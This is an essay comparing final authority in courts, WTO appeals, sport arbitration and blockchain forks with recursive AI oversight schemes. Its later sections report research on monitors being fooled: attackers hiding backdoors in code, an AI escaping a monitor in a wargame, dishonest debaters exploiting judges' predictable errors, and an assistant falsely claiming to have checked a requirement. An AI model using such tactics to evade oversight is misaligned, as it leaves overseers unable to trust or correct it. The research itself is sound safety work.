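When a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) complains that another has broken trade rules, a panel decides the case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), explains that the Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The United States, which says that the Body exceeded its powers, blocked new appointments. *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) recounts that two members' terms expired on December 10, 2019, leaving only one member, too few to hear an appeal. The Body has had no members since late 2020. The blockade began under President Trump and continued under President Biden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*.

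Governments can still file appeals, and a panel's report can't take effect until the appeal is over. Without an appeal, the report normally takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, points out that WTO remedies apply only to the future and only after the appeals process has ended. Suppose an unlawful tariff costs foreign exporters $100 million a year, and an appeal against the ruling waits for five years. Even if the exporters' government wins, nobody has to repay the $500 million.

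Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes a recent example, in which China complained about American tax credits that paid a bonus to clean energy projects for using American steel and components. The United States didn't deny that the bonus broke the rules, and argued only that it protected public morals. A panel rejected this defence on January 30, 2026. In February the United States appealed to the appeals body, which had no members because the United States had kept it empty for years.

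Other governments also appeal to the empty body. Indonesia did so after losing a case about its raw materials, and the EU (2026) complained that this blocked a binding result even though Indonesia could have agreed to arbitration. At the time, the EU had its own appeal pending there in another dispute with Indonesia.

Published counts of these appeals differ. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists appeals in 25 disputes as pending at the end of 2022. *Appellate Body*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives a count of 32 in April 2025, which it attributes to the WTO. But the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the director of the WTO's legal division gave the total as 25, with four in the past year. He may have left out appeals that were already waiting when the Body stopped work, or those that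 the parties have since withdrawn. The best available estimate for late 2026 is therefore between 25 and the mid-thirties.

Some members have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020. They agree to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that Cambodia's arrival brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade. Each case goes to arbitrators chosen at random from a standing pool of ten. The United States and India have not joined. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* describes the American objection that the arrangement repeats the old body's overreach, and the Indian objection that a voluntary group undermines decision-making by consensus. A country that expects to lose cases also has a reason not to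 join.

The void may have discouraged governments from bringing cases. Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, note that members filed fewer disputes in 2022 than in any previous year, and think the possibility of blocking appeals must have contributed. But *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) shows a recovery, with six complaints about President Trump's tariffs. By October 2026, members had brought 55 new disputes since the Body stopped work, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The article quotes the WTO's director general as calling it a "myth" that the system isn't functioning. Many losing governments choose not to appeal, and others settle. Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, expects the loss of final rulings to make governments depend more on bargaining power, which would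 hurt small countries with little to threaten.

On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed filling the vacancies on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of the Body creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to.

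The American complaint deserves some weight, even from people who dislike the remedy. An Appellate Body ruling took effect unless every WTO member objected, and rewriting the treaty is very difficult, so a government that thought the Body had misread the rules had almost no way to correct it. Blocking appointments was one of the few checks a government could use alone. It was very crude, because it also stopped appeals on questions where nobody had complained about the Body.

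The collapse also doesn't prove that trade disputes need an appeal court. In October WTO members discussed making panel reports final, which would restore finality without an appeal. A default rule would also restore it. In the United States, if too few justices can hear a case and they don't expect that to change by the next term, federal law generally leaves the lower court's judgment standing. The WTO treaty has no such rule for an empty Appellate Body, so a losing government can still block a panel's ruling by filing an appeal that nobody will hear.

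### Two courts, each claiming to be last

In 2015 the European Central Bank began buying very large amounts of government bonds to raise inflation towards its target. A group of Germans complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that the bank was making economic policy, which the treaties leave mostly to the member states. The German judges asked the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law, whether the purchases were lawful. In December 2018 the Luxembourg court upheld them.

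On May 5, 2020, the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling. It called part of the EU court's reasoning "simply not comprehensible". It held that the European Central Bank had never shown that it had weighed the programme's benefits against its effects on savers, house prices and public debt, and that the EU court had exceeded its own powers by accepting this. The German court barred Germany's central bank from taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank showed that the purchases were proportionate.

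Each court's argument followed from its own premises. The EU court has held since 1964 that EU law takes precedence over national law, and since 1987 that only it can declare an EU act invalid. If 27 national courts could each do so, EU law would differ from country to country. The German court starts from the German constitution. The EU has only the powers its members gave it, Germany could give away only what its constitution allows, and the German court decides what that is. If the EU court had the last word on the limits of the EU's powers, it could extend them without anyone's consent.

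Germany and the EU handled this dispute peacefully, although Hobbes thought that divided authority of this kind leads to war. The European Central Bank (ECB), which answers to the EU court and wouldn't accept orders from a German one, let Germany's central bank pass on papers showing how the ECB had weighed the effects of the purchases. In July the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. In April 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected a request to enforce its ruling further. The European Commission began legal action against Germany that June and dropped it in December, after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence and promised to use all the means it had to avoid a repeat. The government can't tell the Constitutional Court how to rule, so nobody knows whether that promise would prevent one.

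Neither the German court nor the EU court gave up its claim to the last word. Officials found a way to comply with the German ruling without admitting that it bound the European Central Bank. The German judges had made this easier by asking for an explanation instead of an immediate end to the purchases. A solution would have been much harder to find if one court had ordered a payment that the other forbade.

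### The case for leaving the question open

Constitutional pluralists think that Europe is better off without a single final court. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick developed the view in the 1990s, and Neil Walker and Miguel Poiares Maduro, among others, took it further. It starts from the observation, which fits Hart's theory of law, that EU judges and German judges each follow an ultimate rule that their own legal system accepts, and no third rule ranks the two. Anyone who says that one court is really supreme is therefore just adopting that court's point of view.

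Pluralists argue that the uncertainty does some good, because a court whose judgments might not be followed has a reason to write ones that the other court can accept. In 1974 the German court said it would check European legislation against German constitutional rights as long as the European Community lacked adequate protection of its own. Over the next decade the EU court developed its case law on fundamental rights, and in 1986 the German court said it would stop checking while that protection lasted. Pluralists treat this as the best example of their theory, although the EU court had started to recognise such rights in 1969, before the German court's warning.

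A later dispute with Italy is clearer evidence. In 2015 the EU court told Italian judges to ignore certain time limits on prosecution if those limits let serious tax fraud go unpunished. Italy's Constitutional Court objected that this could punish people under rules that were not in force when they acted. In 2017 it asked the EU court to reconsider and made clear that it might refuse to comply. The EU court answered that Italian judges need not ignore the time limits if doing so would have that effect. Both courts still claimed the last word, and the defendants were better protected than under the first ruling.

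There is also a statistical argument for having two courts with different training and loyalties. If each court wrongly approves 20 percent of unlawful measures, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 4 percent. But if each also wrongly blocks 10 percent of lawful measures, at least one will block 19 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to let an unlawful measure through than to stop a lawful one.

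Critics reply that pluralism works only while everyone tries to avoid conflict, and that it gives an excuse to governments that don't. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its allies, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. At the time, the EU court was ruling against the government's changes to the judiciary. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen and the law professor Laurent Pech had warned two years earlier that autocrats could use pluralist arguments this way.

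Pluralists can answer that they defend disagreement between independent courts that take each other's reasons seriously, which excludes a tribunal under political control. I think they are right about Poland, but somebody has to decide which courts qualify, and the Polish tribunal and the EU court gave opposite answers. So the regress returns in the cases where the stakes are highest. Pluralism seems more useful for describing how cautious courts behave than for deciding how to deal with a reckless one.

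### Sport's final court

The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, Switzerland, has the last word in most disputes between athletes, clubs and sports federations. A party can challenge its awards in Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, but only on narrow grounds such as bias or a breach of basic public policy. A good argument for this arrangement is that a worldwide competition can't easily work if a player is banned in one country and eligible in another.

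RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club, sold an investment company a share of some of its players' future transfer fees. FIFA, football's world governing body, forbids such sales. It fined the club and temporarily barred it from registering players. The arbitrators in Lausanne largely upheld the punishment in 2017, and the Swiss court rejected a challenge in 2018. The club also argued in Belgium that FIFA's ban broke EU law on competition and free movement. A Belgian appeal court held that the award had already settled the matter, and the country's highest civil court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this.

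On August 1, 2025, the EU court ruled that a national rule can't give the arbitration award the force of res judicata until a national court in the EU has had the chance to review whether the award is consistent with the EU's public policy, which includes its basic rules on competition and free movement. This applies at least when the dispute concerns sport as an economic activity within the EU. The review is needed because the club had never really chosen arbitration, which FIFA's rules impose on everyone who wants to play professional football, and because Swiss judges, being outside the EU, can't refer questions to the EU court.

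The arbitrators still decide most cases, and a court can't overturn an award merely because it disagrees with it. But an award that is final in Lausanne may now be unenforceable in Brussels, so sports arbitration no longer guarantees one answer everywhere. Within the EU, national judges have taken over part of the arbitrators' final authority, with the EU court above them on questions of EU law.

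This is a weaker example of rival authority than the bond dispute. The arbitrators' authority rests on contracts and Swiss law, and they never claimed to be the supreme interpreters of EU law. The result is closer to *Brown v. Allen*, where a state court's ruling on a federal question didn't bind federal judges. In both cases, a court objected to another body having the final say on law that wasn't that body's own.

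### Splitting instead of deciding

Augur, which launched in 2018, is a prediction market, where people bet on future events. It runs on Ethereum, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, and its designers wanted to pay out bets without a company or court that could declare the result. People who hold a token called REP report what happened. Somebody first stakes tokens on an outcome, and anyone who disagrees can stake more on a different one. The stake needed to replace the current answer is

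B = 2A − 3S

where A is the total already staked on all outcomes and S is the amount already staked on the challenger's outcome.

Suppose the first reporter stakes one token on "yes". A challenger needs 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2 tokens to change the answer to "no". The total is now 3, with 1 on "yes", so changing it back takes 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3 tokens. The next challenges take 6, 12 and 24 tokens. After each successful challenge, the new answer holds two-thirds of the staked tokens. If it survives, its supporters divide the losing third, which in the original design gave them a 50 percent return. This gives people who know the truth a reason to challenge a lie, and liars a reason to give up early.

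If a successful challenge reaches 2.5 percent of all REP, or 275,000 of the original 11 million tokens, the dispute process ends without a single answer and Augur forks, splitting into separate versions. Reaching that size from a single token would take 19 successful challenges. In one version the answer is "yes" and in another it is "no". Token holders have 60 days to move their tokens to the version they prefer, and they can't move them back. The designers expected bettors to abandon a version whose answer was obviously false, which would make its tokens nearly worthless.

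The split still leaves one version with the last word on the bets, because the bettors' money can't be in two places and is paid out according to the version that attracted the most tokens. Someone who controlled most of the tokens could therefore choose the false answer and collect the bets, but doing so would ruin the tokens. That loss protects the truth only as long as the ruined tokens are worth more than the stolen bets. The protection also requires a question with a clear answer. In 2018 Augur ran a market on which party would control the U.S. House of Representatives after the midterm elections, but the market closed in December, before the newly elected House took office. Honest people could disagree about whether the question meant the old House or the new one, and both versions might have kept some users.

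No dispute reached a fork in Augur's first years, but Ethereum itself had already split over a different dispute. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in the software of an investment fund called The DAO and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million. Most users adopted a revised ledger that returned the money. Others thought nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger for any reason, and kept the original as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who held ether before the split had coins on both ledgers afterwards.

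Neither group had to accept that the other was right, which no court could have offered them. But they no longer shared a single ledger, and businesses had to decide which of the two to support. The split was fairly easy because the disputed property was a list of entries that anyone could copy. Courts mostly deal with things that can't be copied. Ryabykh and the Russian treasury both wanted the same 134,000 roubles, and North Carolina could not have both executed Clyde Brown and freed him.

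## Where do schemes of recursive AI oversight stop?

AI systems produce more work than people have time to check, and some of it is too difficult for the people checking it. Researchers have therefore proposed recursive oversight, in which AI systems supervise other AI systems and are themselves supervised. Each of the main proposals has a final judge, meaning a person, institution or AI system whose verdict ends the checking, although the designers seldom use that term.

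### Schemes that end with a person

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Training rewards each system for winning. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, both should learn to argue honestly.

The judge may be unable to follow the whole argument, so the debaters narrow it down. Suppose one system defends its answer with a calculation of 1,024 steps. It states its result at the halfway point, and its opponent picks the half that contains the mistake. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single step. The judge checks that step and decides the debate. His decision is final, but he relies on the opponent to have picked the right half in every round.

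Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, with the help of a debate between two AIs that could read and quote the text. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. Software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had at least some evidence they could trust.

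Debate doesn't work if nobody can find the bad step in an argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument that is wrong somewhere, but neither side knows where. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge a specific error.

Recursive reward modelling also ends with a person. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an AI system's work, and engineers use its predictions to train that AI system. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed extending this method to work that people can't easily rate, such as a fantasy novel. AI assistants would help a person rate the novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar or assessing how the characters develop. Engineers would first train those assistants by the same method, on simpler jobs. The recursion ends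 with jobs so simple that a person can judge the results without help.

A human makes the final judgment at every level of this scheme, but from the second level on he relies on what the assistants tell him. If the plot summary leaves out a contradiction in chapter nine, he will probably miss it, just as appeal judges missed the faults in Horizon while the Post Office withheld the evidence.

### Trusting the weakest system first

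In nested oversight, a trusted weak system checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger system passes, people treat it as trusted and use it to check the next. No other system in the chain has checked the first overseer, which is also the least capable. In a legal hierarchy, by contrast, the court that no other court reviews tends to be better resourced than the courts below it. The usual reason for trusting a weak AI system is that people can test it more thoroughly and that it would be worse at deceiving them. But its weakness also makes it more likely to miss what a stronger system is doing.

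Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this problem. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker, and they rated the players with Elo scores, a skill scale from chess that predicts win rates. If the overseer's rating is G and the attacker's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

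Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below the attacker wins about 9 percent of games. Each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an attacker. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the other player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the attackers. In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a fault in a program, and the overseer inspects the code. The program passes the normal tests but gives a wrong result for one chosen input. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and decides after five rounds whether the escape succeeded.

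The table's last column gives the estimated success rate of a nested chain whose first overseer is 400 general points below the system people ultimately want to control.

| Game | As general ability rises | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseers improve, attackers don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
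| Wargames | Overseers improve, attackers hardly do | 9.4% |

The 51.7 percent in Debate is less than two points better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so Debate's much higher score isn't directly comparable with theirs. The trend in Debate is more encouraging, because more capable judges did better and more capable debaters didn't get better at misleading them. The trend in Backdoor Code is worse for overseers, because stronger attackers were more likely to write faults that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

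### How many steps should the chain have?

A nested chain works only if every overseer succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances for all n steps:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps to a chain of oversight makes each step easier, because each overseer then oversees a system only slightly more capable than itself, but every added step is also another place where oversight can fail.

Suppose that one point of general ability is worth one point in the game, for overseers and attackers alike. The system at the end of the chain is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, but its rating as an attacker is only 200 points above that overseer's rating. An overseer would therefore lead an attacker of equal general ability by 600 points. If the chain has n equal steps, each overseer faces a system 800/n points more capable than itself, so it leads by 600 − 800/n points.

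| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 333 | 87.2% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 400 | 90.9% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 440 | 92.6% | 68.2% |

The second step more than doubles the chance of success. The fourth adds only two percentage points, the fifth no longer helps, and a sixth lowers the chance to 67.3 percent. If the game gave neither side an advantage when players were equally capable, so that the gap in game ratings was also 800 points, a single step would be best but would succeed only 1 percent of the time.

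Adding a court of appeal has a different effect, because each round of appeals can repair mistakes left by the round before. A nested chain has no way to repair mistakes, because if an overseer passes a dangerous system, that system becomes the next overseer. A nested chain therefore needs accuracy at every step, starting at the bottom, whereas in Cameron and Kornhauser's three-tier model only the top court had to be accurate.

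Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the process, for instance with every new generation of AI. If a chain succeeds 68.3 percent of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after two generations is 0.683 × 0.683, or about 47 percent. If a chain succeeds 99 percent of the time, that chance falls to one half after 69 generations. For comparison, they cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that allows less than one accident with core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

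Nobody has observed these success rates for a whole chain. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the rest, assuming that the steps are independent. In practice, one overseer's mistake could make the next one's more likely, or a later overseer might notice something that an earlier one missed. The attackers were ordinary models prompted to attack, so they may be a poor guide to a system that is really trying to escape. Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect what people like in an answer, so they measure ability imperfectly. In the games, the hidden faults were often obvious to humans. The debates assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken.

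### How well do people judge work they can't check?

If the final judge is a person, the scheme depends on what that person does when the AI system knows more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could discuss it with an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. When the researchers asked the model directly, it got exactly three of each person's four questions right.

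People answering alone were right 55 percent of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71 percent of the time. The model's own accuracy was 75 percent, so they would have done better on average by accepting its answers. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that people working with the model would outperform it.

The average combines two very different results. From the published figures, people ended up right in about 82 percent of the cases where the model's direct answer was correct, but in only 72 of the 192 cases (38 percent) where it was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. People caught the model's mistake by questioning it, either drawing out contradictions or piecing together the truth, in only 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192.

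Half the participants first read arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This had no clear effect on overall accuracy, but it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. It is still hopeful for debate, since an overseer is most useful when the system is wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the incorrect ones.

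An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people and a model together beat either alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that people had relied on their own answers when they already knew them and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a more optimistic idea, that judging a criticism is easier than writing one. A manager, for example, can often assess a report without redoing the work behind it. In their first experiment, 32 graduates took turns at different levels. People who answered 64 maths questions were right 66 percent of the time. Those who first saw two such answers were right 83 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 91 percent when people also read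 two of those second-level verdicts, and to 94 percent with a further level.

A verdict at the highest level, though, draws on the work of about seven people. A simple majority vote among seven first answers was right 86 percent of the time, so the layers improved on voting by about eight percentage points, or five questions out of 64.

In the next experiment, AI models wrote everything below the top level and a person gave the final verdict. The questions were hard enough that the models did better than people working alone. The table shows how often the person's verdict was right.

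| Test and AI model | Alone | With two AI answers | With critiques of the answers | With critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Maths, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Reading the models' answers helped a great deal. The last layer of criticism lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. If each test again had 64 questions, these differences amount to one to five questions, so they could be due to chance. Still, they give little reason to expect more layers to keep helping.

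In ten of twelve comparisons, people's verdicts were also more accurate than the AI outputs they had just read, the reverse of what Recchia and colleagues found. One reason may be that Wen and colleagues showed people two outputs, so people could take a disagreement between the outputs as a sign that a question was doubtful. Wen and colleagues also left out every question that a model always got wrong. The two outputs would often have agreed on the same wrong answer to those questions, leaving people without that sign.

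Even a debate judge's rare mistakes can do a lot of damage if they are predictable. Suppose he misjudges one step in a hundred. If each debate gave him a random step to judge, he would get about 1 percent of debates wrong. But a calculation of 1,024 steps contains about ten that he would misjudge, and a dishonest debater can put a false step at one of those ten, or attack a correct calculation there. Irving, now at the UK AI Security Institute, addressed this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025).

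He also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research assistant honest. One of its main claims is that the assistant's work can tolerate some errors. This claim seems reasonable for a research programme in which other experiments can expose a false result, but it would be much harder to defend for a single decision that nobody can reverse.

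### AI systems as final judges

Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers often let another AI system decide. When Wen and colleagues used AI models at every level, the critics did little to improve on the first answers. Results for one model, Qwen2.5 14B, on questions that were hard for it help explain why. Its verdict was correct 98 percent of the time when both answers it assessed were correct, 56 percent when only one was, and 1 percent when both were wrong. Two levels higher, the last two figures were 52 and 1 percent, so the extra layers mostly passed on what they received. This was a small model, and larger ones may be better at detecting when all the answers below them are wrong.

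An AI system that assesses other judges' verdicts is called a meta-judge. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey the research, which consists mostly of a few small studies. In one, several models scored 350 verdicts and discarded those with low scores, and the rest were more often correct. In another, a single model wrote answers, judged them, judged its own judgments and trained on the results. Its answers improved considerably, but as a judge it still favoured answers because of their order and gave too many high scores, and its agreement with human judges improved more slowly in later rounds. Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking such judges has limited value, because the models share similar biases and mostly check judgments for consistency rather than truth. Human judges on the same court have a similar problem when they work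 from the same misleading record.

AI judges can also be too strict. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI overseers to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review always revealed it. For example, an assistant recommended a restaurant as good for a tight budget, although one reviewer had complained about an $80 meal. Some recommendations came with a brief or detailed account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. In some of these accounts, the assistant falsely claimed to have checked the requirement that the restaurant failed.

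The overseers rejected at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations, however thorough the account sounded. But the most detailed accounts also led some overseers to reject more of the good ones. The most susceptible overseer wrongly rejected 58 percent of good recommendations without an account and 96 percent with the most detailed one. It would have looked nearly perfect in an evaluation that counted only missed errors. The two Anthropic models in the test hardly changed their behaviour. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced the problem in the other three but didn't remove it. Chen and colleagues always left the evidence in plain view, so their results don't show how well any of the five models would find a concealed error.

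Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave an AI system final authority in their research. They had asked six AI models to write programs that calculate, for example, how a plate bends under a load. The models could test their programs and decide when to submit them. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27 percent) failed an independent check against known answers. In 71 of those failures, according to the final classification, the model's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its program.

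Hamdi and colleagues used three AI judges from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, to classify what had gone wrong in each case. The three agreed in 104 cases. The other 145 went to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, which received the evidence and the three verdicts without the judges' names. It was told not to follow the majority. Its decision was final, and it could choose a classification that none of the three had proposed.

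Hamdi and colleagues report how much the first three judges agreed, but not how often the adjudicator was right, and they had no answer key to check its rulings against. They warn that the AI judges may have misclassified some cases. The procedure sent only disagreements to the adjudicator, so if all three judges made the same mistake, their verdict stood without further review.

In another experiment, the same researchers counted the final judge's mistakes. One AI model wrote a program and a second tested it without seeing the source code. Only the tester could approve a submission. The testers approved a program in all 170 trials, and 16 of those programs (9 percent) failed an independent check. Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly approved 6 of 85 programs, and GPT-6 Astra wrongly approved 10 of 85.

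That is much better than the 27 percent for programs whose authors had the last word, but the comparison isn't fair, because Fable and Astra are stronger than most of the six models in the first experiment. A closer comparison is how the same two models did in a single attempt without running any tests, when 13 percent of Fable's programs and 18 percent of Astra's failed. The tester probably helped, though the pair could also run code and had far more time. The researchers could measure the error rate only because they had correct answers that neither model could see. A company that used such a tester on a new problem would have the tester's approval but no way to count the mistakes.

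### Who has the last word over Claude and ChatGPT?

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as published in January 2026, sets out whose instructions they should follow and names a last authority. Claude answers to Anthropic, to businesses that build products with it and to users. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say". Anthropic writes that it has this priority because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not because of "any special virtue or wisdom" on its part. It adds that an AI system that chose a different overseer for itself, or none, would already be behaving dangerously.

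Jackson similarly explained the Supreme Court's authority by its position, not its accuracy. The constitution does let Claude disagree with Anthropic and refuse to take part in something it finds unethical. If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help, but it still shouldn't lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining and shutdown. It would be like an official who can resign but can't countermand the order. Anthropic also describes internal mechanisms meant to stop its own official channels from misusing Claude, so at the top, Anthropic is partly checking itself.

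The constitution also takes priority over Anthropic's other guidelines for Claude. Where it is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, based on the text, Anthropic's explanations and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's intentions. So during a conversation, Claude interprets the document it has to obey. If Anthropic dislikes the interpretation, it can change the text or retrain the model afterwards.

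OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, instead ranks instructions by authority. In the late 2025 version, this "chain of command" has five levels. OpenAI sets the top two, which are root rules and system rules, and nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. Next come instructions from developers, then those from users. At the bottom are guidelines, default behaviours that developers and users can change. Text from a website or the output of a software tool has no authority by default, even if it contains instructions. So if one AI system consults another through a tool, it should treat the reply as information, not as an order, unless somebody with authority has told it otherwise.

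A ranking can't resolve a conflict between two rules of the same rank. When root rules conflict, the Model Spec's fallback is for the model to do nothing. Similarly, when the U.S. Supreme Court divides equally, it leaves the lower court's judgment in place. This fallback is easy to apply when a model is deciding whether to start a task. But if the conflict appears halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, stopping could do more harm than breaking either rule.

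## Can a final judge end AI oversight as it ends an appeal?

Documents like Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec can settle whose instructions an AI system should follow, and a company can give a committee the final decision on whether to release a system. Neither the document nor the committee's decision can guarantee that the system will behave safely after its release.

The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), explains how a verdict can take effect and still be false. Some statements make themselves true, as when the right official says "I appoint you chairman". Searle calls these declarations, and most work only within an institution where the speaker holds the necessary position. The verdicts of judges and umpires are both declarations and factual claims. "You are guilty" changes a defendant's legal status, but it also claims that he committed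 the crime. A judge can therefore lie in giving a verdict, whereas nobody can lie in declaring war. Searle thinks institutions need such verdicts because the argument about the facts has to end before anyone can release the prisoner or send him to jail.

A release decision is mixed in the same way. When a safety committee declares a model safe to release, it gives the company's staff permission to release it. It also predicts what the model will do. If that prediction is wrong, the model is dangerous even though the company's procedure counts it as safe, much as the last runner in Armando Galarraga's game was out even though he was officially safe.

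### The case for a declared stop

Somebody still has to make the final decision. If every check needed a further check, a company could never release a system or shut one down. Endless review isn't a cautious default when reviewers are deciding whether to stop a running system, because the system keeps running while they argue.

A chain of checks also needs a standard to check against, and more checking can't supply one. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system shortens the average wait by postponing the most complicated operations. Whether it has failed depends on what the system was meant to do, and someone with authority to speak for the hospital has to say what that was. If it's unclear who has that authority, a manager who dislikes one answer can look for a colleague or another AI system that will give a different one.

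*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops the point about standards into a procedure for designing oversight. Designers would first ask what information a judgment needs and whether the system's own records contain it, then who should check and how often, and finally who may set or revise the goal. AI systems can do much of the checking, but the authority to change the goal stays with the "principal", the paper's term for the person or institution entitled to set it.

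This separation helps because the best person to authorise a goal may be bad at checking the work. Li and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. So a hospital's directors can keep final authority over what the scheduling system is for without reviewing its schedules themselves, since their changes might make the schedules worse.

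Li and colleagues also show why a final checker can fail even if it reasons perfectly. Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to update one service, and the agent reaches it through a nickname. In one case the nickname leads to the right service, and in another a hidden setting makes it lead to a different one. If the agent sees the same responses in both cases, its records will be identical. A monitor that reads only those records must give both cases the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. A second monitor or a final judge with the same records has the same problem, so somebody has to find out where the nickname leads.

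Li and colleagues use "anchor" for any point where such outside information or human judgment enters the system. An anchor can supply a missing fact or authorise a new goal. A board of directors can authorise a new goal by voting, but it can't find out where the nickname leads that way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't show whether the principal's standard is legitimate, and leave that for society to judge.

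### Evaluators that nobody has certified

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a more general reason to doubt the last evaluator. An evaluator can judge only the differences it can detect. Certifying that it detects enough of them would require a sharper evaluator, which would itself need to be certified. If the number of possible inputs is finite, this chain would reach the sharpest possible evaluator in a finite number of steps, but every step would still rely on an evaluator whose own adequacy nobody has certified.

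Paul Bator made a similar point about courts and concluded that they should stop reviewing a decision at some point. Mahran's argument doesn't support the same conclusion for an engineer, who wants to know whether the system is safe and can't learn that by ending the review.

Both papers are preprints from October 2026 and have not been peer reviewed. Mahran's argument about certainty seems right, but people can still learn a lot about an evaluator that is more capable than they are. A farmer who can't forecast the weather can still judge a forecaster by counting how often it rains when she says it will. This takes many forecasts, and the farmer has to survive the wrong ones. The method is much less useful for a failure that happens once and can't be repaired.

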